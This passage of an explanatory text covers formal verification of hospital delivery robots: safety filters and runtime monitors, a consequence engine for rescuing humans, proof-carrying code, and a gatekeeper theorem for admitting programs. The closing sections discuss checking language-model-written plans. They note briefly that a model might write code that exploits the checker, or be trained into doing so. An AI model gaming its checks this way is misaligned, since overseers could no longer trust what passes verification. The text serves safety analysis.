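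Mitsch and colleagues proved a version of the condition that uses the acceleration A has chosen instead of its maximum. In the example, A needs a gap of 4.29 metres to accelerate at full strength, 3.98 metres to keep the same speed, and 3.67 metres to brake at half strength. If the gap is 4.1 metres, the filter would stop A from accelerating at full strength but let it keep the same speed.

The filter acts before A does anything wrong, unlike a monitor that only reports violations. It also avoids the contradiction in Theorem 2, as does a governor that reads finished instructions. A filter needs an acceptable action to fall back on, and here that action is braking, which always keeps the invariant true.

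A filter for messages is harder to design. It could block "go right" and send nothing, but silence is safe only if B does not rely on A for warnings.

The filter's safety guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also use the proof to generate a monitor that compares the real robot and its surroundings with the model. If B moves faster than V, for example, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping A. Stopping is sensible, but the proof no longer guarantees that A will stop in time.

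### Choosing between predicted outcomes

Stopping is no help if a person is about to fall into a hole and only the robot can block the way. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield study how the consequence engine handles such cases. It narrows down the robot's options as follows:

1. A simulator predicts what each available action would lead to for the humans and for the robot.
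2. Each outcome has a score for how bad it is. The original design suggested 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole.
3. The engine keeps only the actions with the lowest total score for humans. From these, it keeps the ones with the lowest score for the robot.
4. The robot's ordinary planner chooses among the remaining actions, for example by picking the one that brings it closest to its goal.

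If the robot drives on to its goal, the human falls in and scores 10. If the robot blocks the human's path, they collide and each scores 4. The engine is designed to prioritize human safety, so it keeps only the second option, where the human's score is lower.

Winfield and colleagues had tested an earlier version on small robots, some of which played the humans. With one "human", the robot kept it from falling every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

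Dennis and colleagues then rewrote the engine so that a model checker could examine it. They replaced the physical world with a grid of 5 by 5 squares, with a hole in the middle. The robot and two humans started along one side. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker gave these results:

- The robot always reached its goal.
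- The checker could not establish that no human ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human.
- If the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human never fell in.
- If the engine selected an action that it predicted would leave a human in the hole, it predicted the same for all the alternatives.

The third result held for both humans, which is surprising because the robot cannot rescue two people at once. Whenever both were in danger, the hole lay between the robot and the second human, so the robot had no safe path to that person. This happened because the robot always went to the same far corner first. If it had chosen at random among equally good squares, the result could have been different.

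The last result concerns only the engine's predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will step aside, the engine can select a harmful action and still satisfy the property. The proof applies to the rewritten program on the grid, not to the program that ran on the small robots.

The proof also does not establish that the scores are right. The engine adds up the scores of all the humans, so with the suggested numbers it ranks two collisions (8) as better than one fall (10), but three collisions (12) as worse.

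### Programs that come with a proof

If the hospital buys its robots from an outside maker, it may have neither the skill nor the time to prove them safe. It can ask the maker to supply the proof, as Englert and colleagues recommend for intelligent machines. Computer scientists call a program that comes with such a proof proof-carrying code. It could work like this:

1. The hospital publishes its rule and a model of the building.
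2. The maker writes the program and a proof that it follows the rule. For the rule about the junction, the proof might consist of an invariant and a reason why each instruction in the program preserves it.
3. The hospital's checker verifies every step of the proof against the exact program that will run on the robot.
4. If any step fails, the hospital refuses the program.

The maker does the hard work of finding an invariant. The hospital has to trust only its own checker and model, not the maker. Two robots could also use such proofs to decide whether to cooperate.

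A refusal means only that the maker has not proved the program safe. Pérez-Acle shows that if programmers can use a universal language, any such scheme leaves out infinitely many safe programs. If it left out only finitely many, someone could add those to the list of accepted programs. The list would then contain exactly the safe programs, and a machine could check any entry, but no such list can exist.

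### A gatekeeper that doesn't have to judge every program

These omissions matter only if the hospital needs one of the missing programs. Pérez-Acle therefore separates the programs a gatekeeper is obliged to admit from those it is merely permitted to admit. Let P be the set of all permitted programs and O the obligatory ones. The gatekeeper needs a set A of programs that it will admit such that

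O ⊆ A ⊆ P

This means that the gatekeeper admits everything it must and nothing forbidden. The admission theorem has two parts:

- A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P.
- A gatekeeper that may keep some programs waiting forever can do it exactly when some confirmable set A fits.

To prove this, suppose first that a suitable A exists. A gatekeeper can then run the procedure for A and admit the programs that the procedure accepts. Conversely, the programs that a correct gatekeeper admits form a suitable A. The gatekeeper's procedure decides A if it always gives an answer, and confirms A if it may leave some programs without one.

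Suppose P contains every program that never sends a robot into an occupied corridor, and O contains the twelve programs the hospital needs. P is undecidable, but A could be the set of programs that check the corridor sensors in a fixed way before each instruction. If all twelve programs do this, the gatekeeper can admit them after reading their text. It would refuse a harmless robot that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, but the hospital does not need that robot.

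A could also consist of the twelve programs alone, because a gatekeeper can compare any program with a finite list. But the theorem does not establish that those twelve programs are safe, so someone still has to prove it, for instance with an invariant.

Some software already works this way. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. To measure how many safe machines a crude list can exclude, Pérez-Acle examined all possible versions of a small machine with three, four or five states. The simplest safety list admitted only machines that did not contain the forbidden operation. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. For a similar confidentiality list, which admitted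 only machines that published nothing, the corresponding share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These losses came from the crudeness of the lists, since an exact check was possible for all the machines.

Gumbau Mezquita calls such measures "mandatory structural sacrifices", arguing that each gives up generality, a limit on how long checking takes, or an exact guarantee. A filter written in a restricted language blocks choices that the language cannot express. A system that must prove its actions safe cannot carry out a safe action whose proof is too long for the checker. If it also rewrites its own program, it must stop after each change until the checker approves the new version. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate is guaranteed to last only if the system has stopped changing in ways that affect its behaviour.

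This is consistent with the admission theorem. A hospital can list in advance the deliveries it needs, so it loses little by restricting its robots. The maker of a robot meant to learn any task cannot write such a list, and if O has to contain every safe program, then by Pérez-Acle's theorem no suitable A exists.

But the proof by Mitsch and colleagues shows that the restriction need not apply to the whole robot. The collision guarantee holds even if A's planner keeps learning or is rewritten, as long as the filter below it stays the same. The guarantee does not cover anything else the planner might do, such as sending B false messages.

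### Checking what a language model writes

A language model that directs a robot can write a new program or plan for each task, so the hospital may not know in advance which programs it will need. One response is to leave the model unverified and filter the robot's movements. The filter has to run separately from the model. If A had to wait two seconds for the language model before every decision, ε would be two seconds and the gap in the example would grow from 4.29 to 13.9 metres. A separate filter that checks the gap five times a second can brake without waiting for the model.

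The hospital could also check each program before running it, as Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper does. One of Pérez-Acle's experiments covered all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language. Every unsafe program misbehaved by its sixth step, so an eight-step test correctly separated the safe programs from the unsafe ones.

Pérez-Acle also tried cautious methods that gave a verdict only when they had conclusive evidence. Their verdicts were never wrong. They reached one on safety for 98.2% of the programs, but on confidentiality for only 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known. A test that always gave a verdict on confidentiality still rejected 918 compliant programs after 1,024 steps.

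These rates are weak evidence about robot code written by a language model. The experiment included every possible short program, useful or not, while a language model writes much longer programs for a purpose. A model that has seen the checker's code might also write a program that exploits the checker, either because someone asked it to or because its training rewarded programs that passed.

Pérez-Acle also built a program for each of four checkers that never approve an unsafe program. Each program searches for a certificate of its own safety and misbehaves if it finds one. As expected from the proof, no checker certified the program built for it, and none of the programs misbehaved in 100,000 steps.

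A second language model could review what the first one writes, but Pérez-Acle notes that when a trusted model audits or rewrites an untrusted model's code, the guarantees are empirical and not universal. Similarly, a fast trained classifier must make a mistake or decline to answer on at least one program about as long as its own code.

An engineer can make checking much easier by restricting the language the model uses to write plans. Suppose a plan may contain at most 20 commands, such as "drive to the lift" or "wait for B", with no loops, and each command has two possible outcomes. Every plan then has at most 2²⁰ possible runs, or about a million, and a computer can simulate them all on a map of the hospital. It could reliably reject any plan that sends A through a corridor the map marks as closed. But if the technician has put up a ladder since the last map update, the check will approve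 a plan that sends A straight towards it.
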